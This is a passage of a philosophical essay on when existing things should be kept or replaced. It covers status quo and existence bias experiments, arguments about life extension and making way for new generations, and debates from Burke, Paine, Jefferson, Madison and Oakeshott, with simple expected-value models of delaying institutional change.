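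Others object that a preference for what exists is arbitrary, like that of the man in Parfit's standard example, who cares about avoiding pain except on future Tuesdays. Nebel replies that preferring what exists *now* is no stranger than preferring what is good for *me*. The first depends on when someone has the preference and the second on who has it, and nobody thinks all self-interest is irrational. In his view, a preference is arbitrary when no good reason supports it. This seems right, but it means that his defence of the bias is only as strong as the case for conservatism, which he does not claim to strengthen. He also warns that people may use the conservative principle to rationalise keeping things they should change, especially where there is injustice.

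In *Warrants to conserve*, Stanhope (2021) tries to explain why we should conserve valuable things without appealing to the bias. He finds four explanations in Cohen of why we should not destroy valuable things for no gain, rejects three, and develops the fourth. He proposes that some of a thing's ordinary properties, or the value it has because of them, directly warrant conserving it. If delicate carving is one such property, the curator could explain each refusal to swap in the same way, by pointing out that the statue in front of her is delicately carved. Existence would matter only because she can conserve only what exists, just as a doctor can treat only patients who exist.

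This explanation is more attractive than saying that existence adds value. But the statue the museum could commission would be delicately carved too, perhaps more so. Stanhope therefore needs the carving to be a stronger reason to conserve a statue than to make one, and a sceptic will ask why it should be.

### One step of 20 or four steps of 5

If the curator prefers A to B when A exists, and B to A when B exists, she may seem to contradict herself. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who did much of the early work on such preferences, would say she has two sets of preferences, one for each starting point, and never holds both at once. In *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999), the philosopher Frederic Schick asks whether it is illogical to value things by comparison with what we already have. According to Nebel, Schick thinks what we value depends on how we see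 the outcomes, so a mug can count as one thing to someone who has it and another to someone who doesn't.

Nebel objects that this would excuse almost any inconsistency. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the first programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they said instead that 400 people would die under it, only 22 percent did. We could defend both answers by saying that people saw the options differently, so we still have to ask whether the difference they saw matters.

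Preferences that depend on the starting point can also make the result depend on whether a change happens all at once or in steps. Suppose the curator will replace a statue only with one that is better by more than 10. Her museum has a statue worth 100, and she accepts a sculptor's offer to melt it down and cast one worth 120. Now suppose he can reach 120 only by recasting the statue four times, adding 5 each time. She refuses the first recasting, so the museum keeps the statue worth 100. She would also refuse the next recasting if the statue were already worth 105, 110 or 115.

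Nobody can exploit the curator by leading her in a circle, although it looks odd to accept the result by one route and refuse it by the other. Each statue she accepts is worth over 10 more than the one it replaces, so no series of exchanges can bring her back to where she started or leave the museum with a worse statue, though she may miss improvements.

She may be right to miss them if the 10 represents the loss of an existing statue. The sculptor destroys one statue on the first route and four on the second.

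| Route | Gain in value | Statues destroyed | Net, if every loss counts 10 | Net, if only the first loss counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 20 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Four steps of 5 | 20 | 4 | −20 | 10 |

Which column is right depends on why existing things matter. Suppose the sculptor could finish all four steps in one afternoon. If the reason to keep a statue is only that it exists and is valuable, the loss of each of the three intermediate statues counts in full, even though each lasts only about an hour. If the reason is attachment, as Quigley argues, nobody would have time to grow attached to the intermediate statues. The original would then be the only loss that counts, and the curator should look ahead and accept the whole series. If twenty years passed between steps, people would grow attached to each statue in turn, and she would be right to refuse.

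So the curator's threshold isn't irrational in itself, but applying it to each step of the afternoon's work would be irrational if she cared only about losing the original. A threshold is also hard to justify for gradual improvements that destroy nothing. Someone whose memory gets slightly better every year is still the same person, and has no reason to turn down a gain just because it is small.

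Nebel offers a tentative reason to use the status quo as a baseline even where there is nothing special to preserve. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, so one option could be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If so, there may be no way to rank all the options from best to worst, but we could still compare each of them with what we have now and choose the biggest improvement. This argument would help the curator only if Temkin is right, which few people are sure of, and it doesn't explain why she should turn down a small improvement when it is the only one available.

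### What the experiments found

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In one of their experiments, they gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let the students trade. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In four rounds, the students traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. Owners typically wanted around $5.25 for a mug, while the others would typically pay $2.25 to $2.75. The same students had traded tokens with a fixed cash value as theory predicted, so they understood how the market worked.

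A second experiment compared owners with "choosers", who had no mug but could choose between receiving one and receiving money. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash. The median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Buyers, who would have had to pay with their own money, had a median of $2.87. Since choosers and buyers valued the mug at nearly the same amount, the gap between owners and buyers seems to come from owners not wanting to give up a mug rather than from buyers not wanting to spend money.

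Bostrom and Ord describe a similar study in which students received either a mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar and could then swap it for the other. About 90 percent kept what they had. They also report a survey of California electricity customers that comes close to the two-way swap. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who had reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred their current service and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's. Of those who had unreliable but cheaper service, 58.3 percent preferred their current service and 5.8 percent preferred the other group's. The customers were not randomly assigned to their service, so some of the difference may reflect what they needed.

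In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated part of a classic 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. The new study again found the bias in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs, but found little sign of it when people chose the colour of a car.

These studies are about what people choose. *The Existence Bias* (2009), by Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall, reports five studies of whether people also think that existing things are *better*. In the first two, people rated an existing arrangement more favourably than an alternative. In the third, imagining that something would happen made people think it more likely, and they then rated it more highly. In the fourth, people found a shape more attractive the more common the researchers said it was, and the fifth found a similar effect on taste. In later work by the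 same researchers, people who tasted a chocolate liked it more if they believed it had been on sale since 1937 rather than 2003.

*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) found that these biases depend on how much a person resists change. When the researchers reanalysed earlier American data, the participants who favoured a long-standing practice were the more Republican ones, whom the researchers expected to resist change more.

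### What the experiments can show

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that conservatism is just status quo bias turned into a theory. The experiments give this charge some support. Cohen relies on our reactions to examples such as the statue, but those reactions are weak evidence of a reason to keep existing things if we would have them whether or not there was one. The mugs are a particular problem for conservatives, because mass-produced mugs are about as replaceable as anything can be, yet people were reluctant to give them up minutes after getting them. The tendency to keep things is much broader than any reason Cohen describes.

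The experiments do not show that people never have a good reason to prefer what exists. Parents overrate their own children, but they can still have a special reason to look after them. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their mugs or chocolate, and that acting on such a feeling need not be irrational. They think this explanation is less likely for the electricity customers. They also point out that people making an ethical judgement about a policy should not simply report what they like, although other people's feelings about a change are among its consequences.

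The existence bias is more clearly a mistake, since a chocolate does not taste better because its recipe is old. A conservative need not make this mistake, because she can admit that the new statue would be better and still want to keep the old one. But the finding casts doubt on how well we can judge such examples. Someone who agrees that two statues are equally valuable and still wants the old one may be rating it higher without noticing.

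Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends the bias differently. He thinks inborn tendencies like this one probably have some lasting adaptive value, so we should be slower to correct them than Bostrom and Ord suggest. A reluctance to change things may have helped our ancestors, but so did a sweet tooth, to use Bostrom and Ord's example, and it now gives people diabetes. Caution may still be useful today when the outcome is uncertain, but that gives us no reason to keep a statue when we know exactly what we would get in exchange.

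### Once the new thing exists

Replacement can also change what we are able to regret. In another of Parfit's cases, a 14-year-old girl has a child, although she could wait several years and give a different child a better start in life. Her family could reasonably have urged her to wait. But once she loves her child, it is hard for her to wish she had waited, because he would then never have existed.

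Parfit also describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born. His early years were hard for them both, but his life was now well worth living, and he asked whether the politician thought it would have been better if he had never been born. The politician could answer that it is good when fewer 14-year-old girls have children, and that the man is also right to be glad he was born.

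Robert Adams considered this kind of gladness in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (1979). None of us would have been born if history had gone very differently, and history includes many wars and other disasters. Adams argued that someone who is glad to be alive therefore cannot easily complain, for her own sake, that God allowed them. He extended the point to changes within a life. Helen Keller became deaf and blind as a small child, and her life might have gone better if she had not. But Adams thought that such a life would have been so different from the one she had and cared about that it would be unreasonable for her to wish for it.

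Nebel is inclined to agree with him that we can reasonably be glad to have our actual partners, children and lives, even if others would have made things go better. But he disagrees that it would be unreasonable for Keller to wish that she had never been deaf or blind. Nebel's position seems more plausible, since Keller would still have existed to enjoy the other life, whereas the man who wrote to *The Times* would not.

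R. Jay Wallace argues in *The View from Here* (2013) that if the young mother affirms her child's existence unconditionally, she must also affirm whatever was necessary for it, including her decision not to wait. She therefore can't regret that decision all things considered. But this doesn't make the decision justified, and she can still believe that she should have waited, given what she knew and whom she could have helped at the time.

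Wallace thinks the same reasoning has a much less comfortable result for the many people who love work that they could do only in rich institutions. Those institutions might never have existed without serious injustice, so people who affirm their work unconditionally seem committed to affirming the injustice too. Some readers will take this as a sign that Wallace asks too much of affirmation. A scholar can surely love her research and still prefer, on balance, a history with less injustice and no such research, though it is much harder for a mother to say this about her child.

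Replacement is harder still when people remain attached to what they lost. Suppose Job's ten later children would never have been born if the first ones had lived. Because he loves all of them, he could not wholeheartedly wish that the first had lived or be glad of what happened. A museum's visitors are unlikely to feel so torn about a replaced statue, and those who grow up with the new one may never wish for anything else.

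This later gladness is a poor reason to go ahead, because the same reasoning could support the opposite choice. Elizabeth Harman argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) that we often can't justify a choice by predicting that we will be glad of it. The 14-year-old could have used such a prediction to justify either having her child now or waiting and having another one. In the museum's case, too, people will probably be happy with whichever statue they end up with.

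A change of preference can also be good for someone without making the new thing better. Nebel describes Erin, who wants to be a great dancer, fails, becomes a painter, and trains herself to prefer painting so that she won't be miserable. Avoiding that frustration gives her a reason to *want* to prefer painting, but it does not show that painting is better for her than dancing would have been. If she then learned that she could succeed as a dancer, she would have some reason to stay with painting, because she now thinks of herself as a painter. Nebel thinks this reason may be very weak, so it could still be right for her to go back to dancing.

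## Reasons to make way for the new

At 80, Ann can either take a drug and live to 160 or die and leave room for Beth. She might refuse the drug without adding up anybody's well-being, because she thinks that she has had her turn, that the world needs younger people, or that eighty years are enough. *The ethics case for longevity science* (Han and de Magalhães, 2026) reports that ethicists have mostly debated the consequences of longer lives. But poets and philosophers have long argued that the old should make way even if total well-being would be no larger.

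These arguments could support Ann in accepting death calmly when it comes, or turning down a drug that would postpone it. Other people could also use them to justify withholding the drug from her, or even killing her, so that Beth can have her place. Ann may give up her own years, much as she may give away her own money, but it doesn't follow that anyone else may take them.

### Life on lease

In the first century BC the Roman poet Lucretius, in *On the Nature of Things*, imagined Nature scolding an old man who complains about dying. She tells him to stop crying and leave what he has to his sons. Lucretius argues that the old have to give up their matter because future generations need it to grow, and one thing can be renewed only at the expense of another. He adds that "life is granted to none for freehold, to all on lease".

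The argument is weak if taken literally. Ann takes in and gives off matter throughout her life, and Beth doesn't need Ann's atoms in particular. The argument is more persuasive if we replace matter with food, housing or land, which can run short. But then whether Ann has to make way for Beth depends on how scarce these things are, and Ann might be able to free up enough for Beth by living in a smaller house.

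The comparison with a lease partly works in Ann's favour. A tenant has to leave when the lease runs out, but until then the landlord can't give the house to somebody else. We would also need to know how long the lease is. If it lasts "as long as nature allows", its length could change. The philosopher Harris (2002), in *Intimations of Immortality*, supposes that we could alter embryos so that they never aged and their children inherited the change. An endless life would then be natural for them, but he doubts that this would make any moral difference to whether we could cut it short.

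Lucretius wanted to free his readers from the fear of a death they couldn't avoid. Telling people not to resent what they can't change makes sense, but it gives Ann no reason to choose death once she has an alternative. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) goes further and doubts that anyone could find death acceptable once it was no longer inevitable. That seems too strong, since some people refuse treatment that would keep them alive. Still, Lucretius's argument mainly supports accepting one's own death. It offers little reason to refuse the drug and none for anyone to take it away from Ann.

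### Having had one's turn

Another argument is based on fairness. Everyone is entitled to a fair share of life, and when there isn't enough for everyone, people who have had their share should yield to people who haven't. Ann has had eighty years and Beth has had none, so Ann should make way.

In medical ethics this is called the fair innings argument, after a batsman's turn in cricket. Harris distinguishes two versions. The first defines a fair share as a certain number of years, say 70. The second defines it as enough time for a complete life, perhaps including children and the chance to see them grow up. He points out that Nelson Mandela had already lived 70 years before he left prison. If Mandela's claim to life had ended then, he would never have finished the work he is most famous for.

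Christine Overall's *Aging, Death, and Human Longevity* (2002) examines the supposed "duty to die" and concludes that the length of a life matters because it can affect how good and valuable the life is. Overall also argues that biases about race, class and gender have distorted our views of old people. This is a problem for anyone who measures a fair share of life in years, because it is hard to believe that everyone who reaches the same age has had an equal share. One woman of 70 may have spent most of her life in poverty or looking after relatives, and only now have time for plans of her own, while another may have been free to do as she liked since she was 20.

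Fairness matters most when both people already exist. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients, aged 20 and 80, many people would give it to the younger one, who would otherwise have a much shorter life. But if Ann takes the drug, Beth will never exist, so nobody will have been denied a fair share of life. Harris contrasts this with poisoning the water supply. We have as much reason not to add a slow poison that will kill people in a hundred years as not to add a fast one that will kill people today, because there will be people for it to kill. But if we choose not to create future people, he says, we harm no one.

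If Beth will be born whatever Ann does, she can reasonably complain that Ann's generation has kept all the houses and the best jobs. That is a reason for Ann's generation to share, which they can do without anyone dying. Harris suggests a large tax on life extension, or a limit on how many children long-lived people may have. He also mentions a scenario by the biologist Tom Kirkwood, in which people give up their immortality when their second child is born.

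Long-lived people may also cost less than we expect. Harris reports a calculation by the philosopher Søren Holm, who assumes that everyone needs £10,000 of care in old age and that the economy grows by 1 percent a year. Care in 70 years' time then costs just under £5,000 in today's money, and care in 1,000 years' time costs less than 50 pence. But the calculation covers only medical bills, and someone who keeps a house for 1,000 years still prevents other people from having it.

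Even where fairness applies, it doesn't easily justify displacing anyone. Doctors use the fair innings argument to decide who should get scarce treatment, and Harris says nobody has yet used it to defend killing. He thinks life extension would change this. If one treatment stopped ageing for good, Ann would be healthy at 80 and need no hospital care, so enforcing a limit on her lifespan would mean killing her. Harris thinks programming her cells to start ageing again at a set date would be no better than giving her a delayed poison.

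His comparison seems right for a permanent change made before birth. It works less well if Ann needs a new dose every year, because a health service could then stop paying for it. Stopping might be fair if living patients needed the money. But if the only reason was to make room for Beth, doing so would deprive Ann of eighty years for the sake of someone who would otherwise have no complaint.

### Fresh eyes

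Perhaps Beth matters because of what she would bring to the world, even if no one owes her anything. In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humanity needs people who are seeing the world for the first time. They can keep arriving only if others die, so he saw mortality as a blessing for humanity as well as a burden. He also thought mortality was good for the individual, because a mind can hold only so much. Someone who lived forever would have to forget her past, and with it who she was, or live in her memories with no room for anything new.

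Jonas took the idea of natality from his friend Hannah Arendt, the political theorist. Natality is the fact that each birth brings someone into the world who can begin something new. In *未来の複数性への責任*, a Japanese study of Jonas's debt to Arendt, Toya points out that she used natality to explain why human beings are so different from one another, and did not draw an ethics of the future from it. So Arendt can agree that newcomers are valuable without agreeing that anyone should leave to make room for them.

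Leon Kass, an American physician who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, makes a similar argument in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, adapted from a lecture he gave in 2000. He thinks that after enough years, however healthy we are, most of us are no longer surprised by anything or angry about injustice. The young are hopeful and bold, even if they sometimes show it by tearing down what we built. If our children are to flourish, he says, "we must wither and give ground".

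Persuasion's *Against Life Extension* adds that people usually settle on a basic outlook by early adulthood, so longer lives would probably slow social change. How much depends on how long people live. Harris cites an estimate by the biologist Steven Austad that people who never aged would live about 1,200 years on average if they died at the same rate as today's 11-year-olds. The table shows roughly what happens to a population that stays at eight billion.

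| Average length of life | Births per year | Share of people under 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 100 million | 25% |
| 160 years | 50 million | 12.5% |
| 1,200 years | 6.7 million | 1.7% |

A world with so few young people could well be a duller place. Harris agrees that we need new people and new ideas. He even considers what he calls "generational cleansing", in which a society would decide together how long people should live and try to ensure that they died at that age. But he can't see how a society could justify this while remaining committed to the sanctity of life. He also expects expensive treatments to spread slowly, leaving plenty of time to see whether new ideas were becoming scarce.

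There are also less drastic ways to make room for new people. If older professors are holding back a field, a university can make them retire, and if older politicians are holding back a country, voters can limit their terms. Ann could then leave her job at 80 and go on living. This wouldn't satisfy Kass completely, since he cares about the spirit of a society as well as who holds its jobs, but it weakens the case for anyone having to die.

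MacLean gives a different reason for wanting new generations. When we build cathedrals, make art or protect the environment, we value the work partly as a legacy for people who come later. If everyone alive now lived forever and nobody new was born, that part of its value would disappear. This seems right, but it shows only that *some* new people should come after us, not how many or that Beth must be one of them.

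Kass also believes that a limited life is better for the person who lives it. He asks whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 percent more games, and argues that we take life seriously because our time is short. He adds that immortals could not be noble, because they could not give up their lives for anything. Harris replies that a bored tennis player can take up something else. He also notes that people who don't age could still die in accidents or wars, and that someone who gave up an endless life would sacrifice more. Kass concedes that learning and the best friendships might benefit from more time.

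If Kass is right, Ann has a reason to turn down the drug, and society has a reason not to develop it. But he says he sees no virtue in any particular person's death, and he is right to be careful. If the need for people with a fresh perspective could justify displacing someone, it would count against a dull woman of 30 as well as Ann, and it might spare an inventive man of 90. Hardly anyone would accept this, because a person's right to live doesn't depend on staying interesting.

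### Having had enough

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that even someone with no successor would eventually have reason to stop living. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thinks she had run out of categorical desires, and so of reasons to stay alive. He argues that this would happen to anyone who lived long enough, and that living forever is therefore not worth wanting. If her character stays the same, everything that could interest a woman like her will eventually have happened. If it keeps changing, her later life may have so little to do with what she cares about now that she has no reason to want it.

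Harris answers that Williams imagines a person of 42 who can only do what people of 42 could do in 1973. New things to do will keep appearing, and since people who don't age can still die, anyone who does get bored need not go on living. Harris also answers the worry about changing character. Suppose Elina becomes three people in turn, and the third remembers nothing about the first. The first can still want to become the second, and the second can want to become the third. We also care about our grandchildren, although they are not us.

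MacLean suspects that Williams underestimated how much people enjoy repeating pleasant things. He gives the example of his wife's uncle, who met the same friends at a diner for breakfast every morning for decades and looked forward to it every time. MacLean sees no reason why anyone should tire of *Pride and Prejudice*, provided there is enough time between readings.

Whether someone would get bored probably depends on the person. If so, Williams shows that endless life could go badly, not that it must. His argument also has little to do with Ann, who will be only 160 when she dies.

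If Ann does run out of reasons to live, she may reasonably accept death or refuse the drug. In the neutral rule, L would then be small because she has little left to lose. But this gives nobody else a reason to displace her while she still wants to finish a novel or see her friends. The argument also doesn't depend on Beth, since an exhausted Ann would have just as much reason to stop if nobody were going to follow her.

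### Every newcomer grows old

If Beth takes Ann's place, she will eventually be old too. Lucretius wrote that future generations would follow the old man once they had had their fill of life, and Kass likewise says that our children will make way in their turn. The idea that everyone gets a turn is consistent, but we need to know how long a turn lasts.

Newness alone isn't a good enough reason to replace someone. Suppose Beth should replace Ann just because Beth is newer. The day after Beth is born, someone could create Carl, who by the same reasoning should replace her, and someone else should replace him a day later. To justify letting Beth live to 80, we have to say that she is entitled to a full life, or that she still has things she wants to do. But those reasons don't depend on her being new, and they may apply to Ann too.

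Kass might say that Ann should go because earlier generations made way for her. By that reasoning, she would get as many years as they had. But MacLean notes that life expectancy in the United States has risen by more than thirty years since 1900, to 79.6 years. If each generation had to make way at the age its predecessors did, life expectancy would still be less than fifty. Much of the increase comes from fewer children dying, but adults live longer too, and few people think they are cheating their ancestors by doing so.

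A preference for the new can also lead someone to accept worse and worse replacements, a problem that Cohen's preference for the old avoids. The curator with a threshold of 10 could never end up with a worse statue, but suppose a different curator gives every new statue a bonus of 5. She owns a statue worth 100, and a sculptor offers to melt it down and make one worth 96. She counts the new one as 101 and accepts. Once it is in the museum, it loses the bonus and counts as 96, so she will exchange it for a new one worth 92. After ten exchanges she has a statue worth 60, and she would still accept one worth 56.

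## Replacing an institution or a culture

A country can replace its monarchy with a republic without anyone dying. Most people who lived under the king will live under the president, and the monarchy can't feel anything. Unless Nebel is right that survival can be good for an institution, the reasons to keep the monarchy come from how it affects people, including those who have grown attached to it.

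Unlike the cow, the people in an institution or culture can agree to the change, but it is much harder to tell what they would lose. A farmer who has raised calves knows roughly what the next one will be like, whereas nobody in 1789 had seen a French republic. An institution can also outlive its founders, so people disagree about whether the founders, or those not yet born, should have any say in ending it.

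### Burke's distrust of untested designs

By 1790 the French National Assembly had taken over the Church's land and was redesigning the country's government. Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, attacked both changes that year in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. He thought making a constitution was like an experimental science, in that nobody could work out from principles alone how a government would behave.

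A short trial would not show whether a new institution is better than the one it replaced. Burke pointed out that a measure may do harm at first and turn out very well, or begin well and end shamefully. A state's prosperity may also depend on something that looks unimportant. Since good government takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime, he urged "infinite caution" before pulling down an institution that had worked tolerably for ages.

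Burke thought that this experience survives in customs and in what he called prejudices, meaning opinions people hold without working out the reasons for them. He argued that each person's own stock of reason is small, so we do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He also said that English thinkers who look for the "latent wisdom" in old prejudices seldom fail to find it. That is a little worrying, because someone determined to find wisdom in a custom will probably think they have found it even when there is none.

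The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* describes Burke's conservatism as mainly a view about what we can know, and one that allows for gradual reform. In the terms of the neutral rule, he thought that L is usually larger than it looks and that N is mostly guesswork. The comparison also tends to favour the new design, because the faults of old institutions are easy to see, as Burke observed, and an untried design has no record to criticise.

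An institution's long survival is some evidence that people can live with it. But an institution, like the inherited traits Bostrom and Ord discuss, can last without being good for people. It may survive for centuries because it suits those with the power to end it.

Burke also had an argument that doesn't depend on ignorance. He regarded society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, because its aims take many generations to achieve. He thought no single generation was free to dissolve the partnership just because it hoped for an improvement, and that only extreme necessity could justify doing so.

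### Whether the dead can bind the living

Thomas Paine, an English-born writer who had supported the American Revolution, replied to Burke in *The Rights of Man* (1791). Burke had cited Parliament's declaration to William and Mary after the revolution of 1688, which submitted the English people and their descendants to the new monarchs for ever. Paine answered that no parliament could do this, and he called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. He argued that English law did not let anyone control a person's freedom past the age of twenty-one, so a parliament could hardly control people who had not been born.

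Paine thought old laws stay in force because the living have not repealed them, which he counted as consent. He said he was not arguing for or against any form of government. Someone could therefore agree with him that the living have every right to abolish an institution such as the monarchy, and still think, for all of Burke's practical reasons, that abolishing it would be foolish.

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, which Jefferson wrote on 6 September 1789 while he was the American minister in Paris, argues that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct". Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces without using it up.

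Jefferson calculated how long a generation's decisions should last. Using mortality figures from the French naturalist Buffon, he estimated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, then, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law or a debt would be gone. He concluded that no nation could validly take on a debt for longer than that, and that every law and constitution expires after the same time. Enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force and not of right".

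He did not think a power of repeal was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct it. An expiry date shifts the burden from a law's opponents, who would otherwise have to get it repealed, to its supporters, who have to get it renewed.

James Madison, then a member of Congress, sent his objections on 4 February 1790, in a letter published as *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He thought the living could claim the earth only in its natural state. Those who benefit from improvements made by the dead owe them a debt, which they can meet only by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. He added that a loan to resist an invasion also helps later generations and may take more than 19 years to repay.

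Madison also worried that a government that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might be left with no government at all. He expected property to lose value as each deadline approached, because its owners couldn't count on Congress to renew the laws protecting it. Under Jefferson's plan, a country would therefore face these transition problems every 19 years, even if it kept the same laws.

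Madison therefore preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object. He pointed out that without such an assumption even majority rule has no basis, since everyone would first have to agree to be bound by the majority. This is a serious problem for Jefferson, but silence is poor evidence of consent when people have no way to object. Enslaved people in Madison's Virginia, for example, had no vote with which to repeal slavery, so its survival did not show that they consented to it.

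Jefferson's principle can also protect old things. He objected to anyone using up the produce of the land for several generations to come. A generation that destroys something nobody can rebuild takes a choice away from its successors, much as one that makes a permanent law does. This is a reason to avoid irreversible changes, but not to keep something just because it is old.

### Oakeshott's enjoyment of the present

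Burke wanted to keep old institutions because we don't know what will happen without them. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott gave a different reason in *On Being Conservative* (1956). A conservative, as he uses the word, would rather enjoy what she has than look for something else. She values it because it is familiar, and doesn't have to believe it is ancient or better than every alternative. Oakeshott thought this attitude suited people who have something to lose that they have learned to care for.

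Oakeshott also thought that change threatens our sense of who we are, and that we cope by holding on to whatever is still familiar. His example is the Masai, who had to leave their country for a reserve in Kenya. They gave the hills, plains and rivers there the names of those in their old country.

Oakeshott sometimes sounds like Burke. He writes that innovation brings certain loss and only possible gain, so the innovator should have to prove that a change will do good overall. But the gain can be as certain as any loss, as when a town replaces a poisoned well.

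Burke's and Oakeshott's reasons for keeping an institution can apply separately. Suppose a town knows that a new kind of council would work slightly better than its present one. Burke's distrust of untested designs gives the town no reason to refuse the change, but people who are fond of the old council could still want to keep it, which is Oakeshott's reason. If instead everyone finds the old council dreary and nobody knows how the new one would work, only Burke's reason applies.

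As with All Souls, people would probably grow attached to the new council in time, so Oakeshott's reason supports changing slowly more than it supports never changing.

### What waiting is worth

In a simple case, we can calculate how strongly uncertainty favours delay. Suppose the old order is worth 100, and the new one will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal odds. If people replace the old order now and can't go back, they can expect 110 on average.

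If they can first find out which it is, they will make the change only if the new order is worth 160, and otherwise they will keep the 100 they have. That gives an average of (160 + 100) ÷ 2 = 130, minus the loss from delay, D. Waiting is therefore better if D is less than 20. It is better only because it avoids the bad outcome, since the calculation adds no value to the old order for already existing.

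If people can undo the change, they can try the new order now and go back if it turns out badly. If R is the total loss from going back, including what people suffer in the meantime, then replacing now gives (160 + 100 − R) ÷ 2, or 130 − R/2. When R is 10, that is 125, and waiting is better only if the delay loses less than 5. Once R reaches 40, going back is no better than keeping a new order worth 60, so the option to go back has no value.

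Waiting is also less attractive if the chance to change may pass. If it certainly will, waiting leaves people with 100 − D, which is less than the 110 they get by replacing the old order now, so they should replace it now. If the chance will pass with probability p, the expected value of waiting is 130 − 30p − D. Even if delay does no harm (D = 0), this is more than 110 only when p is below two-thirds.

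| Situation | Replace now | Wait | When waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is permanent | 110 | 130 − D | D is below 20 |
| People can undo it at a cost R of up to 40 | 130 − R/2 | 130 − D | D is below R/2 |
| The chance will pass with probability p | 110 | 130 − 30p − D | 30p + D is below 20 |
| Waiting gives the right answer 80% of the time | 110 | 120 − D | D is below 10 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 110 | 110 − D | Never |

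Burke would probably say R is enormous for an old constitution. He wrote that rage can pull down more in half an hour than foresight can build up in a hundred years. But he also thought the effects of a political change may take a long time to appear, so we may learn little by waiting unless somebody else tries the change first. His British readers could learn from what happened in France, which had no such example itself.

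If nobody can learn anything by waiting, the example favours replacing the old order immediately, because the expected value of replacing it is 110 and the old order is worth 100. To defend keeping the old order for good, Burke would have to argue that the chance of getting 160 is below 40 percent. He may have been right to be that pessimistic about France, but that judgement concerns a particular plan and would not count against every new design.

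### Brennan and Hamlin's formal account

The figures of 100, 160 and 60 already measure how good each order would be. Conservatism can also have a mathematical basis earlier, when we work out how much good a change in people's circumstances does. In *Analytic Conservatism* (2004), Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin treat a bias towards the status quo as a key part of the conservative outlook, and ask when it would be good for many people to have it. O'Hara (2014) explains in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind* that they define conservatism as giving the status quo some authority over what we should do.

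Brennan and Hamlin connect this outlook with the economist's habit of asking what is feasible. We know the status quo is feasible because it exists, while a reformer's ideal may be unattainable. According to *Analytic radicalism* (Taylor, 2013), their argument also depends on concave value functions, in which each additional unit of something does less good than the one before.

Suppose a country's land laws produce a harvest of 100 units, and new laws would produce either 36 or 169 with equal odds. The average harvest would rise to 102.5. But extra food matters less to people the more they have, so suppose the value of a harvest is ten times its square root. The old laws are then worth 100, and the new ones are worth either 60 or 130, which averages 95. The reform therefore makes things worse on average, even though the average harvest is larger. Taylor calls this effect quasi-risk aversion.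 The caution comes entirely from the shape of the value function, so it doesn't require anyone to dislike risk as such.

This argument favours the safer option, which may not be the existing one. If the *old* laws produced harvests of 36 in some years and 169 in others, and the new ones reliably produced 100, the same calculation would favour the reform. Applying the argument to the waiting example would count the same effect twice, because the figures there already measure value.

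Taylor modifies the argument by letting people leave for another jurisdiction, and claims that a strong enough exit option can favour radical change. *Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism* (Brooks 2015) examines this claim. Suppose farmers who do badly under the new laws can move to a neighbouring country that has kept the old ones, where they get 100 minus the cost of moving. The reform then beats the old laws, on average, whenever moving costs less than 30. Exit does less for people who can't afford to move, and it doesn't save a culture that exists in only one place.

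In *Practical conservatism* (2016), Brennan and Hamlin point out that a convention such as a common calendar is useful because everyone follows it, so a better one does little good to the first person who adopts it. They present this reason for keeping an existing convention as a practical response to facts about society that needs no special conservative value. Cohen therefore couldn't rely on it if Nebel's genie offered to switch everyone to the new convention at once.

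### When the old order is unjust

A single figure for a whole society can hide conflicting interests. Suppose the old order is worth 100 on average because nine people in ten get 110 and the rest get 10. The new order would give everyone 160 if it succeeded or 60 if it failed, and the two outcomes are equally likely. For the worst-off tenth, replacing the old order now gives 110 on average, while waiting gives (160 + 10) ÷ 2 = 85. They would want to change at once even if delay did no harm, because even the failed version would give them 60 rather than 10. For everyone else, waiting gives (160 + 110) ÷ 2 = 135, so they would rather wait unless they would lose more than 25 from the delay.

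The people who decide how long to wait usually belong to the better-off group. When they call for caution, they may be right that it serves their own interests and still be asking other people to bear the harm of the delay.

A conservative can answer that she wants to keep what is valuable about an order, and that its injustices are not valuable. We can often remove them and keep the rest, as when a college admits women and keeps its library and songs. This is much harder when the injustice is central to the order, as with a hereditary nobility, which would have little left besides its titles if it gave up its inherited privileges.

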